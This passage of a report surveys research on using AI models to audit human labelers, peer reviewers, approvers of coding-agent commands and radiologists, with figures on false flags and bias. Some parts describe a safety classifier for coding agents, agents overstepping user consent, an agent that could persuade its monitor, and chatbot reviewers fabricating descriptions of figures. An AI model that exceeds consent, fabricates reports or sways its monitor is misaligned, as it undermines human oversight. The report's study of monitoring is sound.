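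Retraining gives some evidence that doesn't rely on Gemini. The team trained one model on the original data and another on a repaired version, then measured on about 8,500 test pairs how often each preferred the answer the human raters had originally chosen. Agreement rose from 68.45% with the original data to 68.96% with the repaired data. Deleting every flagged pair instead, including thousands that Gemini had cleared, gave 68.79%. The flagged data was therefore unhelpful on balance, but the gain was small and Gemini's verdicts contributed only part of it.

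During training, the model also failed to learn the choices that Gemini had called wrong. It agreed with 41% of them, compared with 71% in a control group. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that these are genuine contradictions. They probably are, but two choices can contradict each other without either being a mistake. If most raters prefer a cautious answer and a few consistently prefer a frank one, a model trained on all their choices will have trouble learning the minority's preference.

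### One right answer or several?

*Legitimate disagreement* occurs when people give the same item different labels and each label is defensible. An auditor that treats this disagreement as error will flag people for holding a minority view.

It helps to separate the possible causes of a surprising label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in a label into three parts, β + ρ + σ. The first, β, comes from the item, as when "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves it unclear whether the bird or the cage can talk. The second, ρ, comes from a lasting trait of the person labeling, such as a lack of medical knowledge that leads them to reject true claims about vitamin D every time. The third, σ, is a momentary slip caused by something like tiredness.

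An auditor can't tell from a single label whether an error came from a slip, a lasting tendency or a confusing item. To tell a slip from a lasting tendency, it needs the same person to label the item again. To tell either from a confusing item, it needs labels from other people. The model that adds these sources of error together also assumes that each item has one right answer. Chew and colleagues offer a second version, in which each person can have their own true answer, and a way to test which version suits a task better. If the second version suits it better, two people can disagree without either having made an error.

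#### Can a model accept labels it would not have chosen?

*Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) allows for such differences by calling a label reasonable if someone who would have chosen another one can still accept a line of reasoning that leads to it. The study used human labels of the emotions and moral concerns in short texts, where people often disagree.

The Label-in-a-Haystack method gives a language model a list of labelled examples, then has it label one of them again. The model could copy the label from the prompt. If it gives a different one, the method flags the original. Seeing the original label makes the model more likely to repeat it, so the model should reject only labels to which it would otherwise give a very low probability.

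On one emotion dataset, the more capable models accepted most of the human labels but rejected many random ones. They also accepted different annotators' labels at similar rates, even when the annotators' choices had little in common. This suggests the method does more than enforce the model's own preferences. On another emotion dataset, GPT-4o accepted more of the random labels.

In a small test, six of the researchers' colleagues, all male students aged 20 to 28, judged which labels were reasonable. Their judgements matched those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o significantly better than chance, but not those of GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 70B.

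The effect on training was less encouraging. Chochlakis and colleagues trained a small classifier on the original labels and, separately, on the corrected ones, and scored it with F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Correcting the whole dataset, including the test labels, raised F1 from 0.689 to 0.692 in one case and from 0.652 to 0.653 in the other. When they corrected only the training labels and tested on the original human labels, F1 fell to 0.680 and 0.642.

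### Asking people to judge their own reasons

Researchers can ask the people who chose the labels, rather than a model, which ones are defensible. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for a standard language task in which annotators read a short passage and a statement, then decide whether the passage makes the statement true, makes it false, or leaves it open.

Four annotators with training in computational linguistics labelled 500 items and gave a one-sentence reason for each label. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote 1,933 reasons in total. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers call a label an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own reason for it.

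For instance, according to one passage, a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece. Annotators judged the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two thought the passage left this open, because it gives only the lowest price. A third marked the statement false because the passage mentions 5 or 6 cents, not $5. In the second round, this annotator rejected their own reason, so "false" counts as an error under the VariErr rule, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the reason.

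The rule removed 129 of the 878 distinct labels, or about 15%. Agreement between the annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Substantial disagreement remained, with an average of 1.5 accepted labels per item.

An advantage of this rule is that a label doesn't count as an error just because most annotators disagreed with it. But the annotators saw each other's reasons before judging their own, so some may have deferred to the majority. The rule also misses errors when an annotator keeps defending a bad reason. The process is slow too, with each annotator spending about 41 hours on the 500 items.

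#### Can a model predict what people will take back?

Weber-Genzel and colleagues gave GPT-4 the annotators' labels and reasons and asked how likely each reason was to make sense. They ranked the labels from most to least suspicious and counted how many of the top 100 were errors. There were 46 errors using GPT-4's judgements and 47 using the other annotators' judgements of the reasons, compared with about 15 expected from a random ranking. Over the whole ranking, the annotators did better, with an average precision of 46.5% against GPT-4's 31.3%.

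Ranking labels by how few of the four annotators chose them found 42 of the errors. Labels that fewer annotators chose are more likely to be wrong, so an auditor can score quite well just by distrusting those labels.

The researchers found that at most 11 of the 54 labels GPT-4 wrongly placed in its top 100 were on items with a single accepted answer. The other 43 or more were legitimate answers to items that had several. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably find more of the errors. But these results show that false flags are likely to fall mainly on people who gave a defensible answer to an ambiguous item.

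### Handing both rounds to models

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) tried to remove the human labour from this process. Four open language models, from the Llama and Qwen families, wrote reasons for each possible label on the same 500 items. The models then scored how well each reason supported its label. EVADE treats a label as an error if every reason for it scores below a set threshold.

Models can produce a reason for almost any label. Three of the four models gave reasons for all three labels on every item, while the human annotators used an average of 1.76 labels per item. The models also gave high scores when they rated one reason at a time, with averages between 0.71 and 0.85. They usually gave lower scores when shown competing reasons.

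The models confirmed most of the labels that the human annotators had kept. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the models had begun by defending almost every label, and even before any filtering, about half of the labels they defended were ones the annotators had kept. The models were much worse at identifying the labels that the annotators had withdrawn. In the best of 12 setups, the 100 labels ranked as most suspicious included 31 of the annotators' errors, compared with 46 for GPT-4 in the earlier study.

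That comparison involves different models, but GPT-4 also had the annotators' own reasons to work from, which can reveal an error. In one VariErr item about Jesuits in Asia, an annotator chose "true" because "the speaker does not understand", though the item has no speaker. A model that writes its own reasons for the label would not have this clue. This is a good reason to ask reviewers to explain their verdicts before an AI auditor looks at them.

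#### What happened when researchers trained on the cleaned labels?

Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing the suspected errors helped two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, predict how 100 other people had labelled similar items. They used F1 to measure how well the models predicted the labels (higher is better) and KL divergence to measure how far the predicted spread of opinion was from the real one (lower is better). The last row of the table gives the range across 12 versions of the cleaning.

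| Human labels used for training | F1, BERT | F1, RoBERTa | KL, BERT | KL, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.584 | 0.625 | 0.170 | 0.167 |
| Without the errors people found | 0.550 | 0.613 | 0.251 | 0.247 |
| Without the errors models found | 0.586–0.642 | 0.629–0.676 | 0.170–0.246 | 0.159–0.279 |

Removing the errors that models found raised F1 in every version but improved the predicted spread of opinion in only one of the 24 comparisons. Removing the errors that annotators had identified in their own labels made both measures worse.

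One explanation is that cleaning gives more weight to the most popular answer and less to real minority views. Another is that some of the 100 people made the same mistakes that the four annotators later took back, so predicting their answers well means predicting their errors too.

KL divergence is also a crude measure here, because a model can score well by spreading its probability across the labels. BERT scored 0.118 when trained with equal weight on all three labels for every item, better than when trained on the real human labels, though its F1 was only 0.450. The experiment therefore shows that a model's deletions can make labels more useful for predicting the main answer, but not that the deleted labels were mistakes.

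### What does filtering people out remove?

Removing all of a person's labels can do more damage than removing a few suspicious ones. In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data reflects genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing annotators from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system would be, from 0 to 100. When they removed the people who scored similar requests most inconsistently, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests.

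The researchers see much of the inconsistency as noise, and if the scores are noise, the flipped verdicts are corrections. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In another dataset, a person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Such answers are weak evidence of what anyone values. People who had passed attention checks were also inconsistent, so carelessness isn't the whole explanation.

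But filtering out inconsistent annotators also changes which opinions remain. The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, so the filter removes many of the more permissive annotators and leaves a stricter majority. There is no reference standard for harm to show whether the stricter verdicts are better.

The measure of inconsistency may contribute to this pattern, because somebody who rates every request at 95 will be perfectly consistent, and making finer distinctions gives people more chances to contradict themselves. In four of the seven pairs of similar requests, the requests also differed in meaning, and the researchers expected people to rate one as more harmful than the other. On the three pairs with equivalent meanings, about 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points, so the inconsistency is real, but some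 of the differences on the other four pairs may have been good judgement.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, which is some reassurance that the filter doesn't target a particular social group. The filter could still discount permissive opinions, though, because the raters who hold them may come from every group.

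The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether filtering would produce a better reward model, and so a better chatbot. Before anyone discards the work of inconsistent raters, a cautious auditor could ask them to rate some items again and to explain what they took the question to mean. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may understand "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent in their ratings, and clearer instructions would resolve their disagreement.

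### Whose labels would a model wrongly dispute?

There is little direct evidence on which people AI auditors flag unfairly, but studies of models as annotators suggest who is likely to be affected. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), 19 models judged pairs of messages with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). All 19 were more likely to call the AAVE version angry, and 18 were more likely to call it toxic. On average, the models called AAVE versions toxic about 9 percentage points more often and angry about 15 points more often.

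Törnberg did not ask the models to check labels, but an auditor with the same bias would be more likely to dispute a correct "harmless" label on such a message than on the standard version. A rater who knows the dialect and handles many messages in it would therefore accumulate false flags, as would the specialist in one Python library. The experiment used only 20 pairs of messages, all constructed by the researcher, so the size of the effect may differ in real conversations. Its direction was nearly the same in models from nine organisations, so switching to another model is unlikely to solve the problem.

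The Label-in-a-Haystack study comes closer to testing unfair flags, because it measured which human labels the models rejected. One of its datasets contains slurs that LGBTQ+ people have reclaimed. Each text has two harm labels, one assuming the speaker belongs to the group and one assuming the speaker doesn't. The models were noticeably worse at accepting the labels that assumed the speaker belonged to the group. More capable models did better when the prompt contained more examples of that perspective. Chochlakis and colleagues still urge "immense" caution in sensitive settings.

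Language may matter as well as dialect. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on hate speech in Bangla and found widespread bias and frequent confusion between labels. Small changes in the wording of the instructions also strongly affected the models' answers. An auditor with this weakness could flag a Bangla-speaking reviewer under one version of its prompt but clear the same reviewer under another.

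A quick check against a small sample of human labels may miss such biases. Törnberg warns that these biases affect many kinds of judgement at once and depend on cues that researchers may not notice. A better test would keep the content and the correct label fixed, vary the dialect or the speaker's identity, and count how often the auditor disputes the label in each version. People who know the dialect or community would have to decide the correct labels.

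## Can models spot careless or bad-faith reviewers?

An auditor has to look beyond the verdict to judge whether a reviewer was careless or dishonest. Some of the clearest evidence of careless oversight comes from coding agents.

### One dangerous command each

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a study environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in one of the permission prompts. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

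The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check that now replaces most of these prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers rejected only 6 that it allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
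| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic built auto mode to replace the reviewer, but the second row gives an idea of how well it would work as an auditor. Testers wrongly approved 910 commands, and a check that reread their approvals would have flagged 800 of them, a sensitivity of 88%. Specificity can't be calculated from this experiment because every command in the comparison was dangerous. But when Anthropic ran an earlier version of the check on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If one approved command in 1,000 were dangerous, an auditor with those two rates would raise 88 correct flags and about 400 false ones per 100,000 approvals, a precision of 18%.

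Real approvals are also harder to judge than the ones in the experiment, where nobody had asked for the dangerous command. A developer may approve the deletion of a branch because she wants it gone. The earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Auditing approvals is harder still, because clicking "approve" is itself a form of consent, and the auditor has to work out whether the developer meant it.

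#### Was it carelessness?

A low catch rate could mean that many testers didn't know the command was dangerous. The fall in the catch rate during a session is better evidence of carelessness. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Testers are unlikely to have forgotten what the commands do in that time, so habit or fatigue probably explains much of the drop.

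But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Placing the dangerous command at random would not fully solve this, because only testers with long sessions could see it late.

The 13.6% figure may not hold for developers at work either. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results when it made that product the default. If the dangerous commands were mostly of the kind its classifier targets, 89% overstates the classifier's general performance. But only a very unusual selection of commands could produce a gap of 800 to 6 by itself.

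Some evidence comes from real use. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the grades came from a model.

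Many developers avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Among people who use Claude Code from the command line, 5% have a standing rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as allowing anything that runs through Python. These sessions would contain no approvals, so an auditor that examined only approvals would see nothing wrong in them.

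#### Why the result doesn't identify careless people

The experiment measures how a group behaves, so it can't be used to judge any one tester. If each of the 1,053 testers had a 13.6% chance of noticing a dangerous command, about 143 would catch it. The result would be the same if 143 testers read every prompt and the other 910 read none. A second dangerous command would distinguish the two cases, because about 19 testers would catch both commands in the first case and all 143 would in the second.

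An auditor that flagged everyone who missed the command would flag 86% of the testers. A miss rate that high probably has more to do with the job than with the people doing it.

### Shallow reasons in peer reviews

When a reviewer only clicks "approve", an auditor has almost nothing to read. Scientific peer reviews contain pages of argument, and researchers have used them to test whether models can recognise poor reasoning. The reviewers in these studies were judging other scientists' papers, not AI output.

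In *LAZYREVIEW: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for criticisms that dismiss a paper by rule of thumb instead of analysing it. One reviewer wrote that an approach was "still useful but not very novel", without naming any earlier work that resembled it. Experts labelled 500 passages, using 16 categories of lazy thinking and two more for passages that were sound or too unclear to classify. The most common type of lazy thinking was a demand for extra experiments with no explanation of why the paper needed them.

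The team tested seven small open models on sets of 50 passages. With written guidelines and one worked example, the best model correctly classified 88.8% of passages as lazy or not lazy. It scored 71.1% without the example, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 52.3%. Training on part of the dataset raised the best score to 91.2%, a difference of about one passage in 50. Identifying the type of lazy thinking was much harder. The best score was 31.1% with an example and 59.4% after training, compared with 5.1% for always choosing the most common type.

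These models are old and small, and a current one would probably do better. But the experts found the task difficult too. When two of them used the conference's existing guidelines, their agreement was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer guidelines with examples raised it to 0.52 on a new set of passages. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be legitimate disagreements.

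The test was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because GPT-4 had already picked out passages that looked lazy. In a check of 100 of these passages, about a quarter turned out to be fine. The scores don't measure how many lazy arguments a model would find, or how many sound ones it would flag, if it had to search the whole review. Giving the models the full review alongside the passage usually made them less accurate.

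A lazy argument doesn't prove that the reviewer was lazy. Someone who has read every page and knows the field well may still write "not very novel" and leave out the references. The labels may be more useful as advice to reviewers. In a small experiment, PhD students rewrote 50 reviews, some with the lazy passages marked and some with only the standard guidelines. Judges found the rewrites done with marked passages more constructive in 70% of comparisons, and those done with only the guidelines more constructive in 25%.

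### Checking a review against the paper

A question that the paper already answers is better evidence that the reviewer didn't read it properly. For *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students checked 657 points from reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They judged that the papers already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions, and that 15.2% of the criticisms were wrong or relied on a false premise.

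Eight language models then tried to identify the same faulty points. Their agreement with the students was 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 is chance, and their F1 scores were 0.4 to 0.5. According to Ryu and colleagues, most of the disagreements came from faulty reasoning by the models. In some others, the model gave the score that a minority of the students preferred.

Models agreed with people significantly more when they judged the premises of each criticism one at a time than when they judged the whole criticism. A language model listed the premises, including the unstated ones, and a logic program checked that they led to the conclusion. If they didn't, the model tried again. Judging premises separately could help an auditor of AI oversight, because a flag could name the false premise and a second person could look it up.

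Even a correct flag may not indicate carelessness. A reviewer who asks how large the training set was may have missed one sentence in a long paper. Six such questions in one review would be stronger evidence of carelessness.

### An audit of people who judge AI agents

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) used a model to audit people reviewing AI output. Each annotator compared six pairs of actions by AI agents, such as two versions of an email to a school about a pupil's eyesight. They marked whether each version leaked private information or left out something useful, chose the better one and explained why.

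A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, then checked every explanation. It scored how specific each explanation was and checked whether it supported the annotator's choice, contradicted the boxes they had ticked, or mentioned details that did not appear in the scenario or the emails. The model was told to audit the annotator's work and "not decide hidden ground truth", which here meant whether the email leaked anything. This restriction is sensible because people disagree about privacy, and an annotator with unusual views can still give a specific and consistent explanation.

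The researchers manually reviewed annotators with a high rate of flags. When they confirmed that an annotator's work was poor, they removed all of it. They also used the time records to remove clearly rushed cases. The final dataset contains 3,516 annotations from 599 people.

Manual review matters a great deal when each person gives only six explanations. If the auditor wrongly flagged one sound explanation in ten, about 11% of conscientious annotators would get at least two flags by chance. Manual review can catch these errors, but it can't show how many poor explanations the auditor missed, because it focused on people with many flags.

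The website also made it easier for careless annotators to look careful. After annotators submitted their first answers, it showed them an AI-written summary of each email and let them revise their explanations. The summary let honest annotators correct oversights, but it also gave careless ones specific details to copy. An auditor could guard against this by comparing the explanations from before and after the summary appeared.

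Explanations can also mislead an auditor by persuading it. Anthropic hides the coding agent's own messages from auto mode's classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to allow a risky action. When the company tried including those messages and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on the real risky actions. An auditor of human reviews could similarly judge the item before reading the reviewer's reasons.

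### Cameras that watch drivers

Many cars have software that judges whether a person is supervising a machine. A partially automated car steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. A camera tracks the driver's gaze, and the car warns drivers who seem to be looking elsewhere. Shu reports in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (2026) that a European Union rule requiring distraction warnings in all new cars took effect in July 2026.

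Independent tests of the safeguards in partially automated cars have been discouraging. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, published ratings of 14 systems. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024). To be rated good, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position, among other things. IIHS noted in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* that in each category, at least one system did well, so the fixes already existed. Some manufacturers were already updating their software, and newer cars may do better.

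These ratings cover the design of the whole system, including its warnings and emergency procedures, and do not measure what share of distracted drivers the camera detects. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* mentions two studies in which drivers did not always pay attention despite monitoring and reminders.

#### How the monitoring failed

Two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, show how a monitor can miss distraction. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated both crashes and published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

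In San Antonio, a Ford hit a stationary car at about 75 miles per hour and killed the other driver. The Ford's driver, distracted by the infotainment system, had repeatedly looked away from the road. The Ford's driver monitor timed each look away, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. If the alert comes after five seconds, a driver who repeatedly looks away for four seconds and then back at the road for half a second will never trigger it, despite spending most of the journey looking at something else.

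In Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stationary cars and killed their drivers. The NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver was impaired, speeding and probably using her phone. The camera could not distinguish watching the road from looking at an object held in line with it, so she could have used the phone without getting an alert.

When the NTSB announced its findings in 2026, it called the monitoring ineffective at detecting distraction or disengagement. Its report recommends looking at patterns of glances over a longer period, which would address the San Antonio problem but help less with the Philadelphia one, where the direction of the driver's gaze looked normal.

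An auditor of office work could easily repeat both mistakes. If it checked only that a reviewer had scrolled through the document in the last minute, the reviewer could pass by scrolling occasionally without reading. And a reviewer who is looking at the code may not be thinking about it.

#### Does looking longer mean checking better?

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files containing deliberate faults. The researchers labelled some passages as AI-written, but people had written all of the code, so any difference in how participants read the passages came from the label.

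Participants spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length. Short jumps usually indicate close reading and long ones indicate skimming, so the researchers concluded that participants had spent more time reading but had not read more thoroughly.

This is a reason to be careful with time records, but not to ignore them. Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many faults people found, so they can't rule out that the extra time helped. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more of the bugs.

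### Reviewers who hand the work to a chatbot

A reviewer may paste each item into a chatbot and submit its answer. Even if the answer is right, whoever wanted a human check has received another AI system's opinion instead. That opinion can also be poor. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested models as peer reviewers of scientific papers and found that they missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received.

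An auditor can check for the last of these failings by comparing the description with the file. If it describes a figure that wasn't in the file, it can't have come from reading the file, and the auditor can flag it as false without having to prove that a chatbot wrote it.

When reviewers only choose between options, they leave no text to examine, so an auditor has to compare their choices with those of other reviewers and a chatbot, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues. The scores can help the auditor decide whose work to look at first. They are a poor basis for refusing to pay someone, because an honest reviewer who often agrees with the chatbot may also score badly.

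False accusations are a serious risk because there are usually many honest reviewers. The PrivacyAlign dataset had 599 annotators. If none of them had used a chatbot, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of honest people would still flag about 12. People who are wrongly flagged could lose their pay or their account, and it is hard to prove that you wrote something yourself.

A detector that looks for the chatbot's style may also flag the wrong people. A reviewer working in a second language might judge every item carefully, then have a chatbot correct the grammar in their rough notes. Their text could look machine-written even though the judgement is entirely their own. Another reviewer could copy the chatbot's verdict and type a short reason in their own words, and the detector would miss it.

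The simplest alternative is to ask people whether they used AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers about crowdworkers' use of chatbots, included a question on whether respondents had used generative AI to fill in the survey. People may answer honestly if nothing depends on their answer, but a worker who expects to lose money by admitting AI use has a good reason to lie.

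An auditor could also check whether reviewers are copying a chatbot's verdicts by seeding errors that popular chatbots miss. A reviewer who repeats one of a chatbot's mistakes may have made it independently, but copying becomes much more likely if they repeat eight out of ten unusual mistakes. Before concluding that a reviewer copied, the auditor should check how often people without a chatbot make the same mistakes, since some errors are hard for anyone to spot. A short conversation about a few of the verdicts would give the reviewer a chance to explain.

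### Deliberately bad feedback

A single review can show visible problems, such as a false statement, a contradiction or an impossibly short completion time. Bad faith often produces none of these, so detecting it depends on looking across a reviewer's decisions to see which ones are wrong and in what direction.

A rater who wants to push a chatbot's behaviour in some direction only needs to answer dishonestly on the relevant subject. If that subject makes up 3% of their work, doing so will lower their overall accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, and golden questions on other subjects won't catch them.

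An auditor can check raters on each subject separately, but with enough comparisons, some honest raters will look bad by chance. Suppose honest raters disagree with the auditor on 20% of items, and each rater sees 30 items per subject. An honest rater will disagree on about 6 of the 30 and has only about a 1 in 4,300 chance of disagreeing on 15 or more, so that much disagreement looks like strong evidence against a rater. But checking 200 raters on 50 subjects takes 10,000 comparisons, and about two honest results will look this bad by chance.

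Testing raters on a fresh set of items on the same subject would clear nearly all the unlucky ones, but not someone with a sincere minority view, whose answers may look just like a saboteur's. The auditor can establish that the pattern is real, but people would have to ask the rater about the reasons, which a saboteur can lie about.

Raters who coordinate their bad answers are even harder to detect, because they look reliable to any method that rewards agreement. To catch them, an auditor would need golden questions on the affected subject or verdicts from people outside the group.

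### Bias that appears only across many reviews

Reviewers can also cause harm through a bias they don't know they have. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to each check one piece of student work. The work came with a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers had chosen themselves. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had.

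A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers, the list showed four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the mark of 5 was too harsh. For the rest, it showed only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too generous. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far these were from the fair mark.

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI system than when they thought it came from a colleague. Their own marks were on average 1.59 points from the fair mark in the first case and 1.39 in the second. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the 1.39-point gap. For the generous mark, the supposed source made no reliable difference.

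The label probably affected teachers through their trust in the grader. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought the grader was competent corrected less of the error, and this accounted for much of the label's effect. The researchers treat this as suggestive, because they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or were confident with technology, though the differences between these groups are uncertain.

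If teachers behave this way at work, students whom the software marks too harshly will lose out. One teacher's answer wouldn't be enough to show this behavior, because a teacher who raised the 5 only to a 6 might have done the same if a colleague had given the 5.

Even a large set of AI-marked work might mislead an auditor. When the original mark was labelled as an AI's, teachers' own marks were further from the fair mark if the original was generous (about 1.8 points) than if it was harsh (about 1.6). An auditor that saw only these results would correctly conclude that generous marks were the bigger problem, but would miss the bias. To find it, the auditor would have to compare these teachers with others who saw the same harsh mark under a colleague's name.

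Detecting biased overrides, like those of the racist admissions overseer imagined by Sterz and colleagues, also requires careful comparison. An auditor could start by counting how often each overseer overrides the system for different groups of applicants. But unequal rates aren't proof of bias. If the system ranks one group too highly, a fair overseer will override it more often for that group, and one who overrides it equally for everyone will leave its errors in place. So someone qualified has to judge a sample of the applications without knowing what the overseer decided. If an overseer handles only a few applicants from a small group, there may never be enough decisions to tell whether that overseer is biased, even when the office's combined records show bias.

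## What has AI auditing found in medicine?

Hospitals routinely run clinical audits, in which staff compare the care patients received with an agreed standard, change what falls short and measure again. Radiology departments also check their work by double reading, in which a second radiologist reads a scan that a colleague has already reported. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of only 1% to 3% between radiologists in everyday practice, so double reading takes a lot of expert time to find a few errors.

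An AI version of double reading uses two programs. One lists the abnormalities it finds in the image, and the other lists the abnormalities mentioned in the radiologist's signed report. If the first list contains something the second lacks, the system flags the case, and a radiologist looks at it again. Because this happens after the first radiologist has signed the report, the software can't influence the original reading.

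### Chest X-rays at two Dutch hospitals

Topff and colleagues tested a commercial system of this kind on 25,104 chest X-rays from a general hospital in Tilburg and a cancer centre in Amsterdam. The system checked for seven kinds of finding that could harm a patient if missed, such as lung nodules, broken ribs and air around a collapsed lung.

The software flagged 5,289 of the X-rays, or 21.1%. A radiologist who worked for its maker, Oxipit, reviewed them all and kept 47. Radiologists at the two hospitals then confirmed 35 of those, about 0.7% of the original flags, as missed findings that mattered. In seven of the 12 cases they rejected, the finding wasn't clearly there. In three others, it was already known and hadn't changed since earlier scans, which Oxipit's radiologist couldn't see.

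The audit found 25 missed nodules, six small pockets of air around a lung and four areas of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung. Some of these 35 missed findings were serious. In one case, a radiologist had reported the X-ray of a 63-year-old patient with ovarian cancer as normal, but the software marked a spot in the right lung, and a CT scan showed that the cancer had spread there.

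The false flags came partly from the program that read the reports. A radiologist may write "known extensive disease" instead of naming each abnormality, and the program then treats the unnamed ones as missed. In a sample of 529 flagged reports, 17.8% used vague wording of this sort. If a hospital counted flags per radiologist, those who write tersely would seem more careless at reading X-rays than they are.

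Oxipit's radiologist needed less than five hours to review all the flagged cases, or under nine minutes for each error that the hospitals eventually confirmed. That is about three seconds per case, which would normally be suspiciously fast. Topff and colleagues explain that most of the flags were obviously false and only a few needed a longer look. This is plausible, since the software highlights the area that triggered the flag. But people tend to stop paying attention when more than 99% of alarms are worth dismissing. Nobody rechecked the 5,242 dismissed cases, so some may have contained real errors.

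Nobody examined the 19,815 unflagged X-rays either, so the system's sensitivity is unknown and the 35 confirmed errors are a minimum. Topff and colleagues point to another study in which the same image algorithm detected 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for radiologists' reports. But that study used the algorithm to pick out normal X-rays, and detecting that an X-ray is abnormal in some way is easier than detecting the particular abnormality a radiologist missed.

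The design also misses errors of interpretation. If a radiologist describes a nodule but wrongly calls it harmless, the two lists match and the system flags nothing. The same would happen if a doctor accepted an AI tool's wrong explanation of something plainly visible on the scan.

### Fewer flags, and errors already known

A narrower audit can produce far fewer false alarms. Topff and colleagues describe one that looked only for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm on emergency CT scans. It flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and radiologists added corrections to the reports for 34 of them, about two-thirds. The audit would have missed every other kind of error.

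At an NHS trust in the English Midlands, Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023), in *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, ran software over about 13,000 chest X-rays and CT scans that radiologists had already reported. The software flagged 330 possible misses. Two senior radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements, confirmed 63 of them, a precision of 19.1%.

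The share of flags that reviewers confirmed varied widely between conditions. They confirmed 29 of 63 flags for emphysema and 16 of 37 for a widened aorta, but only 10 of 109 for lung nodules and none of 33 for pneumothorax (air around the lung). In 65 of the 109 nodule cases, the text program had again failed to recognise the radiologist's wording, often because the report used a word like "lesion" or "metastases" instead of "nodule".

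The NHS auditor's reported precision was nearly 30 times the Dutch auditor's, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the reviewers used different standards to confirm a miss. The Dutch hospitals confirmed a miss only if it could have changed the patient's treatment and outcome. The NHS reviewers confirmed anything that should have been in the report. Bhatia and colleagues say that none of the NHS misses were clinically significant, so their auditor might have found nothing by the Dutch standard.

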